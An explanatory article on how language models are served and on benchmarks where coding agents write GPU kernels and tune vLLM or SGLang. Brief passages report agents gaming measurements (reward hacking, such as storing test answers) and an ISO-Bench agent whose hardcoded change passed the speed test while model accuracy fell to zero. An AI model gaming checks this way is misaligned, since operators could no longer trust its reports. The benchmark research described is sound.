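# AI agents that diagnose, tune and rewrite the software that serves language models

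## How a language model is served and where time is lost

The serving stack is the software and machines that connect a large language model to its users. It consists of a router that sends each request to a suitable machine, a serving engine that loads the model and schedules the work, small GPU programs called kernels that do the arithmetic, and the GPUs and network underneath. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are widely used serving engines. The stack affects how long a user waits and how many users one GPU can serve, and therefore what an answer costs, but a well-built stack doesn't change the model's answers. In *A2Optimizer*, Lee, Jeun and colleagues (2026) report that software changes alone raised the output of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, fourteenfold on the same GPUs.

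Specialists used to do this tuning by hand. Coding agents, which are language models that edit code, run commands and act on the results in a loop, now do a growing part of it. These agents also run on a serving stack, sometimes the same one they are tuning. Speeding up that stack then gives them more or cheaper computation for their next round of work, which creates a feedback loop. The possible gain depends on where the time goes when a model answers a request.

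### One request, from prompt to answer

When a programmer asks a model to explain an error message, the server first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then picks a copy of the engine to handle them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM's code made this choice as of August 2025. The load balancer scores each copy by adding four times the number of waiting requests to the number of running ones, then picks the copy with the lowest score. Large services consider more factors. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) lists geography, spare capacity and type of chip, and then, within a cluster, the length of the prompt and whether a machine already holds saved work for it.

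Inside the engine, the request joins a queue. At each step, the scheduler selects some requests, the GPU runs the model once over all of them, and the engine adds the new tokens to each answer and removes the requests that are finished.

A new request begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During prefill, the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every prompt token in every layer. It uses these vectors to draw on the prompt when it generates later tokens, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. In the next phase, decode, the model produces one token per step, using the newest token and everything in the cache, until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

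vLLM hands out cache memory in blocks, each holding 16 tokens by default. When the blocks run out, new requests have to wait, or the engine evicts a running request and recomputes its cache later. Either way somebody's answer stalls, and the cause is a shortage of memory that no faster kernel would cure.

The engine can also save work when two prompts begin with the same text, by reusing the stored keys and values for the shared part (prefix caching). This matters a great deal for coding agents, which resend the entire conversation at every turn with only the latest result added. AgentX is a public benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis built from recorded coding sessions. vLLM's developers report that its median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and that the engine can find more than 96% of the input already in its cache.

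### What the user notices and what the operator pays for

Users notice two delays. The time to first token (TTFT) is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, and it covers queueing and prefill. The time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that. The operator, who pays for GPUs by the hour, cares about throughput, the number of tokens or requests completed per second on given hardware. Operators usually promise limits on both delays. MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, requires 99% of requests in its interactive test of Llama 2 70B to have a TTFT of at most 450 milliseconds and a TPOT of at most 40 milliseconds. Forty milliseconds per token is 25 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read.

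Operators raise throughput by batching, which means running many requests through the model in the same step. Modern engines use continuous batching, re-forming the batch at every step so that a new request can join without waiting for the others to finish. Batching slows the response to each user somewhat, and a simple memory calculation is enough to estimate by how much.

### The hardware limit

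To produce each token with an ordinary (dense) model, the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes (16 bits) each, occupies 16 GB. NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of the SXM version of its H100, a common data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, as 3.35 TB per second. One pass over the weights therefore takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, so a single user's answer cannot be generated faster than about 209 tokens per second (3,350 ÷ 16). The GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle during single-user decode. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the general rule that the maximum speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the weights, and observe that extra arithmetic power does not raise it.

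When a server batches 32 users, the GPU reads the weights once per step and computes one token for each user. If only the weight reads took time, 209 steps per second would yield about 6,700 tokens per second. But the GPU must also read each user's separate KV cache at every step, which adds time. For Llama 3 8B, Patel and Singh put this cache at 537 MB for about 4,000 tokens of context. At that length, 32 caches total 17 GB, more than the model's weights.

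| Load on one H100, 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | Memory read per step | Most tokens per second for each user | Most tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, counting weights only | 16 GB | 209 | 209 |
| 32 users, counting weights only | 16 GB | 209 | 6,700 |
| 32 users with about 4,000 tokens of context each | 33 GB | 101 | 3,230 |
| 1 user with about 128,000 tokens of context | 33 GB | 101 | 101 |

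With realistic prompts, the GPU does fifteen times as much work for 32 users as for one, but each user gets half the speed. This trade-off between total throughput and speed per user is central to serving, and memory limits how far it can go. The weights leave 64 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for at most about 119 caches of this size. With unlimited memory, arithmetic would become the constraint at a batch of roughly 300, and each additional user beyond that would slow everyone in proportion. Overloading a server can reduce both throughput and speed per user. When Lee and colleagues raised the load on an untuned server from 32 simultaneous requests to 64, its throughput fell from 82 to 29 tokens per second per GPU, and the speed each user saw fell from 151 to 42.

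The hardware limit, which some engineers call the speed-of-light reference, is the best speed that a GPU's arithmetic and memory bandwidth would allow. Memory bandwidth usually sets this limit in decode, but arithmetic sets it in prefill because the GPU handles thousands of tokens in one pass. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second on ordinary matrices, and each token requires about two operations per parameter. A model of this size would therefore need at least 2.3 seconds to process a 142,000-token prompt, before counting the attention between tokens, which grows faster than the prompt. With 96% of the prompt in the cache, the same calculation gives about a tenth of a second.

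The limit depends on the model and its precision, and several standard techniques work by changing what the GPU has to read. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the example model shrinks to 4 GB and the single-user limit rises to 838 tokens per second. Rounding the weights can make the answers worse, so in a fair comparison the faster system must pass a test of output quality, called a quality gate, before its speed counts.

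Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the GPU reads the model's weights. A method that needs little compute drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Gordic explains that the standard acceptance rule gives exactly the same output distribution as decoding without drafting. A single user can then receive more than 209 tokens per second, although the GPU still makes at most 209 passes per second.

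Parallelism spreads the work over several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU reads only its share of the weights but must constantly exchange partial results with the others. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs, and data parallelism runs separate copies of the model side by side. Expert parallelism distributes the specialised sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of them for each token.

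Real systems fall short of the limit, sometimes far short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode in plain PyTorch, which is a general machine-learning library rather than a tuned serving engine. Llama 3.1 8B with a 2,048-token context reached 30% of the limit on an H100, or roughly 62 tokens per second, and 78% on an L4. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated tokens only a little over four times as fast.

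Launch overhead is part of the explanation. The CPU has to start every kernel, and a fast GPU finishes each small job and then waits for the next. CUDA graphs remove most of this overhead by recording the whole sequence of kernels once and replaying it. In Chen's test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made decode 1.26 times faster on the H100 but only 1.03 times faster on the L4, which fits the explanation because the H100 is the faster GPU. Chen attributes the H100's gap to launch overhead, but this seems too strong, because the graphs only cut the step from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. The limit was about 4, so most of the excess remained. vLLM records these graphs at startup by default, so an agent asked to speed up vLLM starts from a baseline that already includes this gain.

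Chen's quantisation results show a similar problem. On the L4, 4-bit weights should have cut the step time from 62 milliseconds to about a quarter of that, but three common implementations took 59, 45 and 17 milliseconds. All three compressed the weights, but only the fastest had kernels that could use the compression to save time on that GPU.

### Why a faster part is not a faster service

A step also contains more than one kernel. Its duration is the sum of many kernels, of communication between GPUs, and of work on the host processor such as scheduling. Suppose a step takes 10 milliseconds, one kernel accounts for 3 of them, and an engineer makes that kernel three times faster. The kernel now takes 1 millisecond and the step takes 8, so the step has become 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds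 up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

Even an infinitely fast kernel would make this step only 1.43 times as fast. Once the kernel's speed has been tripled, it takes only an eighth of the step's time, so tripling it again would speed up the step by just 9%.

For this reason, the speedup that matters to an operator is the one measured end to end, on the whole running service. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which kernels that ran 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation made the service at most 1.25 times faster. Isolated tests can also mislead because they use a few fixed input sizes, while in a live engine the batch, and with it the input sizes, changes from step to step.

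### Configuration, code and the agent's loop

An agent can change the engine's configuration or the code of the serving stack. Configuration covers the options the engine already exposes, such as how to split the model across GPUs, how many requests to admit to a batch, how many tokens to draft, and which kernel library to use. Code changes include writing a new kernel, fusing two kernels into one, or changing the scheduling rule.

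Configuration alone can greatly affect serving speed. By default, vLLM processes waiting prompts in order of arrival, so one long prompt can fill step after step while short requests queue behind it. vLLM's developers set an existing option that caps any single request at 512 prompt tokens per step. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, this raised total throughput by up to 93% and made answers stream about 2.3 times faster for the slower users, but the long request's first token arrived later.

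Ten configuration options with four values each give over a million combinations, and trying one on real hardware means restarting the engine. Operators can search without an agent, since vLLM comes with a script that looks for settings under a latency target, but a script covers only the settings and values that somebody has specified. Configuration and code also interact. Splitting a model differently changes the sizes of the matrices that the kernels receive, and a new kernel can shift the bottleneck and change which setting is best. It still helps to judge an agent's settings and its code separately, because a good setting relies on features that the engine's developers have already built and tested, while new code may go further but may also fail in ways that nobody has tested for.

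For either kind of change the working routine is much the same:

1. Measure the whole service under a realistic load.
2. Diagnose where the time and memory go, usually with a profiler, a tool that records how long each operation takes.
3. Change one thing.
4. Check that the outputs are still correct.
5. Measure again, and keep the change only if the service as a whole has improved.

The agent then diagnoses the system again, because by Amdahl's law every success moves the bottleneck elsewhere. In the version of this cycle that Lee and colleagues use as their baseline, one agent chooses the changes and several others code them in parallel. OpenAI describes a similar cycle on its production traffic.

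Testing a change is the slowest step. A change that helps at low load can hurt at high load, so each one has to be tested at several load levels. On a server with eight H100s, Lee and colleagues needed about 1.3 hours to test one change at five levels, and they spent well over half of that time starting and warming up the system before measuring anything.

Checking the agent's work is the weakest point. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) treat the task as an optimisation problem in which the agent must find the lowest-cost action that meets all correctness, security and service requirements. The agent never directly observes whether an action meets them. It sees test results, which are evidence only about the conditions tested. For example, a server can pass a test with short prompts and fail on long ones. An agent can also raise the measured score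 without doing the intended task, for instance by storing the answers to the test questions. This is called gaming the measurement or reward hacking.

### Who serves whom

Many operators now self-host models, which means running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, on their own GPUs. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* gives two reasons to self-host models for coding agents: prompts and source code stay in-house, and at high volume a dedicated cluster costs less than buying tokens from a closed model's developer. At lower volume, a dedicated cluster usually does not save money.

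Common agent programs can use a model that runs on the operator's own cluster. *Use Coding Agents with On-Premise Inference Services*, a manual from the software vendor Alauda, shows how to set this up for opencode, Codex CLI and Claude Code. The server that an agent has been asked to improve may then also generate all of the agent's tokens.

An agent gets faster from its own improvements only if they are applied to the server that runs it. In the most common kind of experiment, the agent tunes a server for a different model. Lee and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 5.5 tune vLLM for four open-weight models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. This helps the operator of those models but doesn't make Claude faster. Such experiments can show whether agents can do this work, but they contain no feedback loop.

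An agent that tunes its own server does its next round of work on the improved stack. However, most engine settings take effect only after a restart, which takes the agent's own model offline in the middle of the task unless a second copy is available. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents its benchmark as an opportunity for agents to design "the serving systems supporting their own operation". But the agents tested ran on larger models and built servers for small Gemma and Qwen models, so the experiment is an example of agents tuning another model's server.

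In the remaining arrangement, a company's model tunes the service through which the company sells it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol this way in 2026, on routing, kernels, configuration and the small draft model that speeds up the main model's own decoding. Faster serving frees GPUs, and the company's managers choose whether to use them to serve more customers, lower prices or develop the next model.

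## Benchmarks of single GPU kernels

Researchers set coding agents to work on single GPU kernels before they tried whole serving engines. Lee and colleagues explain that a kernel is a well-defined task because an existing implementation of the same operation, called the reference, defines the correct output, and running the kernel by itself shows how fast it is. Testing a kernel does not require starting a server or simulating real traffic, so an agent can try many versions in the hour or more that one full test of a service takes.

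Agents now beat the usual baselines on most of these tasks, but the speedups shrink sharply when the kernels run in a working service. For language models, very little of the gain has remained so far.

### How an agent writes a kernel

When a model adds two arrays and then rescales the result, ordinary PyTorch runs a separate kernel for each operation, so the GPU writes the sum to memory and then reads it back for the rescaling. A fused kernel does both steps while the numbers are still on the chip. The PyTorch version is slow but easy to understand, which makes it a good reference. The agent writes the fused version in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, a Python-based language whose compiler handles many hardware details.

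*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind built at Amazon on Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, a worker agent receives the PyTorch definition and the sizes and number formats of the inputs, but no existing kernel. It can search NVIDIA's code libraries and the web. The agent writes a draft, compiles it and runs it on a B200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Separate programs then compare the output with the reference for every input size in the benchmark. They accept differences within a set tolerance, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding and the two outputs rarely match exactly. If the kernel passes, its reward is its average speedup over the benchmark's baseline.

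The system saves each correct kernel in an archive with its timings, profiler data and a link to the kernel it came from. A controller agent reads the archive, picks a kernel to build on or asks for a new design, and gives the next worker one direction to try. The agents keep no memory between attempts, so they learn from earlier work only through the archive.

The controller can build on a slow kernel, since a new structure can be slow until later steps tune it. A search that kept only the current best would discard such a structure. On one low-precision problem, the speedup rose from 6.25 to 27.36 over a chain of 270 steps, 76 of which brought no gain or made the kernel slower.

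Qu and colleagues ran more than a thousand agents at once and found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited the search. One repair to the test system let them evaluate 3.6 times as many candidates per hour. Given equal time, the controller won on 35 of 38 problems against a conventional tree search that follows a fixed formula. It was about as good as the formula at picking what to try next, but it made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. Each problem group made 73–85% of its improvement in the first 15% of the run.

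People still approved repairs to the system, decided which kernels to submit to the public ranking, and moved agents towards problems where the system was just behind first place.

Checking a kernel against a reference establishes its correctness only for the inputs tested. One of the fastest kernels gave the right answer at every size, but its 16-bit numbers overflowed when Qu and colleagues tested it on extreme values. They replaced it with a safe kernel, and the speedup on that problem fell from 1.62 to about 0.48, which is slower than the baseline. The median finished kernel is about 7,000 lines long, so reading the code can't replace good tests. Some agents also gamed the measurement, and Qu and colleagues had to add checks during the run to catch this.

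### KernelBench and the PyTorch baseline

KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made this task popular. It has 270 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations suited to fusion, 50 complete models, and 20 harder tasks from models on Hugging Face. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the generated kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch. In the original tests, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

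Agents have since come close to the top score on this test, at least for the short sequences. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models those 100 tasks. With a single attempt, GPT-5.4 beat PyTorch on 4% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 35% and GLM-5 on 37%. The figures rose to 95%, 99% and 97% when the researchers gave each model 15 trials, with test results after each, and occasionally restarted it with a short summary of what it had learned. Much of that rise came from having more tries. When the researchers took ten independent answers per task, without feedback, and kept the fastest correct one, the models beat PyTorch on 63%, 69% and 76%.

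The typical gain was much smaller than the averages. GLM-5's kernels had a median speedup of 1.68 over PyTorch, but a few enormous speedups raised the average to 22. Compared with torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, its kernels were faster on 76% of tasks, with a median speedup of 1.43.

PyTorch is also a weak baseline. KernelBench uses its default "eager" mode, which runs one operation after another without fusing them. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating hardware limits, reports that eager PyTorch takes 4.3 times the minimum possible running time on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times on its complete models. An agent's kernel can therefore easily be faster than PyTorch and still be slow for the hardware. Many of the complete models, such as ResNet and BERT, are also years old, and an agent can score well on them without using the newest features of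 current GPUs.

### Scoring against the hardware limit

NVIDIA's benchmark SOL-ExecBench replaces the software opponent with a physical one. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models and kept 235 of them as problems, most with 16 different input sizes. For each, they calculate the shortest time in which a B200 could do the work:

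*T*(limit) = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The score then compares the kernel's time with this limit and with the time of a baseline implementation:

score = (*T*(baseline) − *T*(limit)) ÷ [(*T*(kernel) − *T*(limit)) + (*T*(baseline) − *T*(limit))]

If the hardware limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 60 scores 0.83, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A wrong kernel scores 0. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware limit.

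NVIDIA's own agents reached a median score of 0.732 with PyTorch as the baseline. Their best solutions then became the new baseline, so later scores are harder to achieve and can't be compared directly with 0.732. By 11 November 2026, Qu and colleagues held first place on the three public leaderboards they had entered. The last two columns below use the benchmark site's estimate of how fast a perfect kernel would run.

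| Board | Problems | Mean score | Speedup over baseline | Speedup of a perfect kernel | Remaining factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04 | about 10 | about 2.5 |
| Fused operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62 | about 10 | about 2.8 |
| Low-precision operations | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19 | about 38 | about 4.1 |

The low-precision board has the highest score but also the most room for improvement. The score measures how much of the baseline's excess time over the calculated limit a kernel has removed, and the low-precision baseline was so far from that limit that even a large remaining gap lowers the score only slightly. Qu and colleagues left the score out of their agents' reward because it flattens out at high speedups. The estimates of remaining room are rough and may be too high, because the calculated limit assumes that the GPU never slows down to save power or shed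 heat.

The ranking changes quickly. Qu and colleagues lost first place on two leaderboards in early November and regained it a few days later by publishing more of their kernels.

How researchers organise the agents affects the result. In *KernelArc* (2026), a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 undid several changes in a row on one problem and stalled at 0.441, below the baseline's 0.5. A group of agents reached 0.546 on the same problem.

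Expert-written kernels are a harder test than PyTorch baselines, and the hardest to beat are attention kernels, which specialists have refined for years. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports agent-written attention kernels that ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on Hopper GPUs (the generation before Blackwell) and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell. They also beat the fastest alternative available by 10% on Hopper and 7% on Blackwell. The agent that wrote these kernels was guided by questions. Another agent, given reference material but no such guidance, was stuck at 0.48 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 after 44.7 hours. Each approach had only one run, and the guided agent had just built a similar kernel, so the comparison is weak evidence for guiding agents with questions. The evidence for the kernels' speed is stronger because the tests covered more than 300 cases.

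### Tasks from real servers, and a compiler that agents can change

FlashInfer-Bench (Xing and colleagues, 2026) takes all its problems from language-model serving. FlashInfer is a library of GPU kernels that serving engines use. The benchmark's 26 problems come from recordings of the operations that vLLM and SGLang perform on real workloads, including the input sizes and data. They cover the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek model families. Shen and colleagues name FlashInfer-Bench as one of two projects that have tested generated kernels inside a serving engine.

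SOL-ExecBench includes the same 26 problems, and NVIDIA's first agents did better on them than on any other group, with a median score of 0.789. Qu and colleagues have since produced kernels for all 26 that the site accepts as correct, but they keep the official scores private. The mean score on their own GPUs was 0.853, but those GPUs run at a higher clock speed than the official ones, which inflates the score.

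FlashInfer-Bench also supplied the tasks for a contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems. Each track had a separate mode where the agent had to run the whole process by itself, according to SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team that competed in two of the tracks. Teams had 13 weeks to optimise five kernels.

In all these benchmarks the agent works with a fixed compiler. When a kernel crashes or runs slowly, the agent sees only an error or a single running time, neither of which identifies the decision that caused the problem. *CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change the compiler as well. The agents, which run on GPT-5.6 Sol, write kernels in a language in which they state which group of threads does each job, where the data is stored and which steps must wait for others. A checker can then identify a specific conflict before the kernel runs,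 and a cost model filters out candidates that look slow. When a type of failure recurs, agents add a new check to the compiler or a new construct to the language, and people decide whether to accept the change.

Ye and colleagues tested whether CAKE helps by giving the same model the same clustering task with CAKE and with plain CUDA, three times each, with 80 million tokens per run. The median run with CAKE reached 1.14 times the speed of a tuned baseline. The median run with plain CUDA reached 0.93 times and took about twice as long. The result is only suggestive, because there were three runs each and the ranges overlap (1.04 to 1.21 with CAKE, 0.85 to 1.15 with plain CUDA).

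For language models, the agents wrote kernels for Kimi Delta Attention, a form of attention that carries a running state from one part of the prompt to the next. The agents could time the official kernel, FlashKDA, but couldn't read its code. Their prefill kernel was on average 2.05 times as fast as FlashKDA over six input shapes, and their decode kernels were 1.14 times as fast as FlashInfer's over 30 shapes. Ye and colleagues also confirmed that the prefill kernel worked inside SGLang while it served Kimi K3, but the factor of 2.05 applies to the kernel alone.

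### What happens when the kernels go into a model

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws 384 tasks from 47 models, including language models, image generators and robot controllers. The baseline for each task is the kernel that production software already ships, and the vLLM kernels come from its July 2026 release. Five agents spent a total of 6,900 agent-hours optimising about 130 operations on B200 GPUs, and the researchers then put the winning kernels into 11 complete models. The speedups were 1.6 to 6.6 times in isolation but at most 1.25 times in use.

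Most of the winning kernels did not work there. Oliaro and colleagues first installed each agent's full set of kernels unchanged, and only 22 of 110 installations ran correctly. The usual causes were a conflict with the compiler that optimises the whole model, or a crash on an input size that the isolated test had not included. They then removed the faulty kernels and timed the rest. The table gives average speedups over the production kernels.

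| Agent | Single operations | Fused operations | Whole layers | Complete models | Models that ran correctly, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.81 | 2.66 | 4.74 | 1.09 | 6 |
| Codex | 1.62 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 0.96 | 5 |
| KDA | 1.64 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 1.13 | 11 |
| AKO | 1.84 | 3.35 | 6.48 | 1.15 | 7 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 9 |

The 1.25 comes from a further round in which AKO rewrote its larger kernels on top of the smaller ones it had already finished. Kernels that agents write separately often don't work together. Of the winning whole-layer kernels, 37% gave wrong results once the smaller kernels beneath them were also agent-written.

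Ranking the agents by kernel score also gives the wrong order. Claude Code matched or beat KDA at every level when kernels were tested in isolation, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's worked in six. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 5. KDA adds a planning stage and a review by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the benefit of those steps appears only once the kernels are installed in a model.

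Dr. Kernel is the only entry whose developers trained a model specifically for this job. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for kernels that test well. According to Zeng and colleagues' comparison, CUDA-L1, another system trained with reinforcement learning, beat PyTorch on 98% of KernelBench's 100 short sequences on an A100 GPU. Against production kernels, however, Dr. Kernel got only 53 of 132 operations right, and those were on average slower than the originals. It is a small model, with 14 billion parameters, and it used 53 agent-hours on the main round, compared with 1,171 for Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the training method is at fault. Nine of the 11 models still ran correctly with Dr. Kernel's winning kernels, but no faster than before.

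The average of 1.25 overstates the gain for language models because it covers all kinds of models, and the large gains came from others, such as an object detector (up to 2.2 times) and a protein-folding model (1.7 times). Language-model serving stayed within 6% of its speed with the production kernels. For comparison, Oliaro and colleagues found that ordinary vLLM releases had raised the median model's throughput on the same type of GPU by 7% over the preceding four months.

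### Where the speedup goes

Amdahl's law explains part of the loss, since a faster kernel doesn't speed up communication or scheduling. For example, Ye and colleagues' agents cut the running time of a small matrix-multiplication kernel by 18–23%. This raised throughput by up to 7.6% when SGLang served GPT-OSS-120B on one GPU. On four GPUs they found no measurable difference, probably because the GPUs then spend part of each step exchanging results.

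A kernel's measured speedup also depends on what is timed. For a fused mixture-of-experts kernel, Ye and colleagues measured a speedup of 6.2 when they timed the whole call, but only 1.2 when they timed the work on the GPU. The old version launched five separate GPU jobs, with gaps between them. An engine that replays recorded CUDA graphs already avoids most such gaps, so the smaller number is probably closer to what an operator would gain.

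Input sizes are another reason. Oliaro and colleagues recorded 12.4 million calls to the operations in their test models and found about 87,700 distinct cases. Their isolated test uses 582 of these, at most five per operation. When an operation's input size depends on the number of tokens in each step, the engine produces thousands of sizes, and a kernel tuned for five of them may be slow or crash on the rest.

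Mixture-of-experts models are harder to benchmark because a layer's running time depends on how its tokens are divided among the experts. Artificial inputs divide them differently from real requests, so a kernel tuned on artificial inputs is tuned for the wrong loads. Oliaro and colleagues measured the imbalance in one layer of a Qwen3 model with 128 experts, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every expert gets the same load and rises as the loads become less even. Real user requests gave 0.34, random numbers fed directly into the layer gave 0.23, and random text tokens gave 0.48. The random tokens also overloaded the wrong experts, since only 4 of the 16 busiest were the same as with real requests.

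Benchmarks usually clear the GPU's cache before each run to make timings repeatable, so the kernel has to fetch its inputs from main memory. In a running model, those inputs are often still in the cache because the previous layer has just produced them. Zeng and colleagues describe a convolution kernel that was much faster than the original in isolation but made the full image model slower, because its advantage was in fetching data that the full model already had in the cache. They also describe kernels that read past the end of their input. This can go unnoticed in a small test because the neighbouring memory happens to be readable, but the same read can crash the program in the full model.

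### Testing every kernel inside the model

Zeng and colleagues designed LLM4LLM to avoid these losses. The user supplies a script that runs the model on a typical workload. The system profiles that run, finds the parts that take the most time, and sets up separate tasks for prefill and decode, since a kernel that speeds up one may not help the other. An agent then writes candidate kernels and tests them on inputs recorded from the real run. The system installs each promising candidate in the model and keeps it only if the outputs are still correct and the whole run is faster by a minimum margin.

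All ten models tested became faster than they were in eager PyTorch, by an average of 3.91 times on an A100 and 6.98 times on an H100. No large operator would use eager PyTorch to serve a model, so these results don't refute FastKernels. Mamba models, an alternative to the transformer that eager PyTorch runs very badly, also raised the averages a great deal. One of them became almost 33 times faster on the H100. The four ordinary transformers became faster by an average of 2.2 times on the A100 and 2.5 times on the H100.

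Zeng and colleagues' attention kernels were competitive with FlashAttention at some input sizes and slower at others. On the Mamba models, whose expert kernels cover less of the surrounding work, the agents' kernels matched or beat the expert ones in several cases. This fits the results in FastKernels, where agents gained most on the models that specialists had tuned least. Every test ran on a single GPU without continuous batching, so the results don't show how much the same method would gain on a production server.

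## Benchmarks that compare agents with an expert's known change

A kernel helps an operator only once it works inside a large codebase written by other people. To test agents on such code, researchers take a real project, undo an improvement that an expert made to it, and ask the agent to improve the code as much as the expert did.

vLLM and SGLang are open source. Contributors propose each change as a pull request, and maintainers merge it if they accept it. The project's history therefore holds the code before and after every improvement, often with the command that the contributor used to measure the gain. The benchmark's builders restore the code to its earlier state, withhold the expert's solution, and give the agent a description of the problem. When the agent has finished, they run the original measurement on its version and on the expert's.

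For example, vLLM's code for calling FlashAttention reshaped its data in a place that made the CPU do extra work, until an engineer moved the reshaping elsewhere. *ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave the old code to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent found the same solution and raised throughput by 21%.

An expert's result is a useful standard because it is harder to beat than plain PyTorch and, unlike the hardware limit, is known to be achievable. Researchers first compared agents with experts in this way on ordinary software, where the agents did badly. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents solved under 5% of the 102 optimisation tasks in one 2025 benchmark and achieved less than 0.23 times the experts' speedup in another, which had 498 tasks.

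### ISO-Bench: the right bottleneck, but often no working fix

For ISO-Bench, published in February 2026, Nangia and colleagues searched about 23,700 changes to vLLM and SGLang and kept 54 as tasks, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. The agent had two hours per task and one H100. It passed the speed test if its version was at most 5% worse than the expert's, usually measured by time to first token.

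An agent can pass this test by accident. If the expert's gain was only 4%, for instance, a patch that does nothing useful is still within 5% of the expert's result. Nangia and colleagues therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare each patch with the expert's and judge whether the agent had worked on the right bottleneck. They call an attempt a true success only if it passes both tests.

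| Agent program and model | vLLM: right bottleneck, of 39 | vLLM: true success | SGLang: right bottleneck, of 15 | SGLang: true success | True success, of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 18 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
| TRAE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31 | 11 | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 28 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| TRAE-Agent, GPT-5 | 34 | 7 | 15 | 13 | 20 |

Nangia and colleagues conclude that measuring speed alone overstates agents' ability by up to 20 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Code on SGLang, which succeeded on 47% of tasks by speed alone but had true successes on only 27%, a difference of three tasks. Over all four agents, 100 of 216 attempts passed the speed test, but in 15 of those the agent had worked on something other than the stated bottleneck. In one of the 15, the agent wrote fixed array sizes into the code for Bamba-9B,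 and the model's accuracy fell from 32% to zero. All the true successes kept the model's accuracy within tolerance.

On vLLM, the agents worked on the right bottleneck in 81% of attempts but succeeded in only 28%. The gap was widest for TRAE-Agent with GPT-5, which targeted the right bottleneck 34 times and succeeded seven times. Nangia and colleagues infer that agents understand these problems but fail to implement the fix. The agents clearly failed at implementation, but the evidence that they understood the problems is weaker, because the bottleneck was already given in the task description. Also, nobody checked the judging model's verdicts against human ones.

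The ranking of the agents depends heavily on the codebase. Claude Code was best on vLLM and worst on SGLang, where TRAE-Agent did much better with the same Claude model. But over all 54 tasks, the four agents scored almost the same. The results suggest that agents of that period could match an expert on about two tasks in five, but they are weaker evidence that any one agent was the best.

Three open-weight models produced no working optimisation, and Nangia and colleagues' website for *ISO-Bench* describes how each failed. MiniMax-M2.1 planned for 75 steps without running any commands. GPT-OSS-120B tried to write imitations of PyTorch and other libraries. GLM-4.7 made valid edits, but misread an error message and repeated the same operations until it ran out of steps.

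### Φ-Bench: no credit for equalling the expert

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, cover training software as well as serving. Their 85 tasks come in three formats:

- 55 kernel tasks, in which the agent completes or speeds up one function in one file;
- 20 repository tasks, in which it adds or speeds up a feature that involves several files;
- 10 end-to-end tasks, in which it receives a workload and a goal and may change anything in the repository.

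The builders made some tasks by undoing a merged change, and others by deleting a piece of working code or writing a new problem based on a research paper. Every task runs on one NVIDIA H20, a data-centre GPU.

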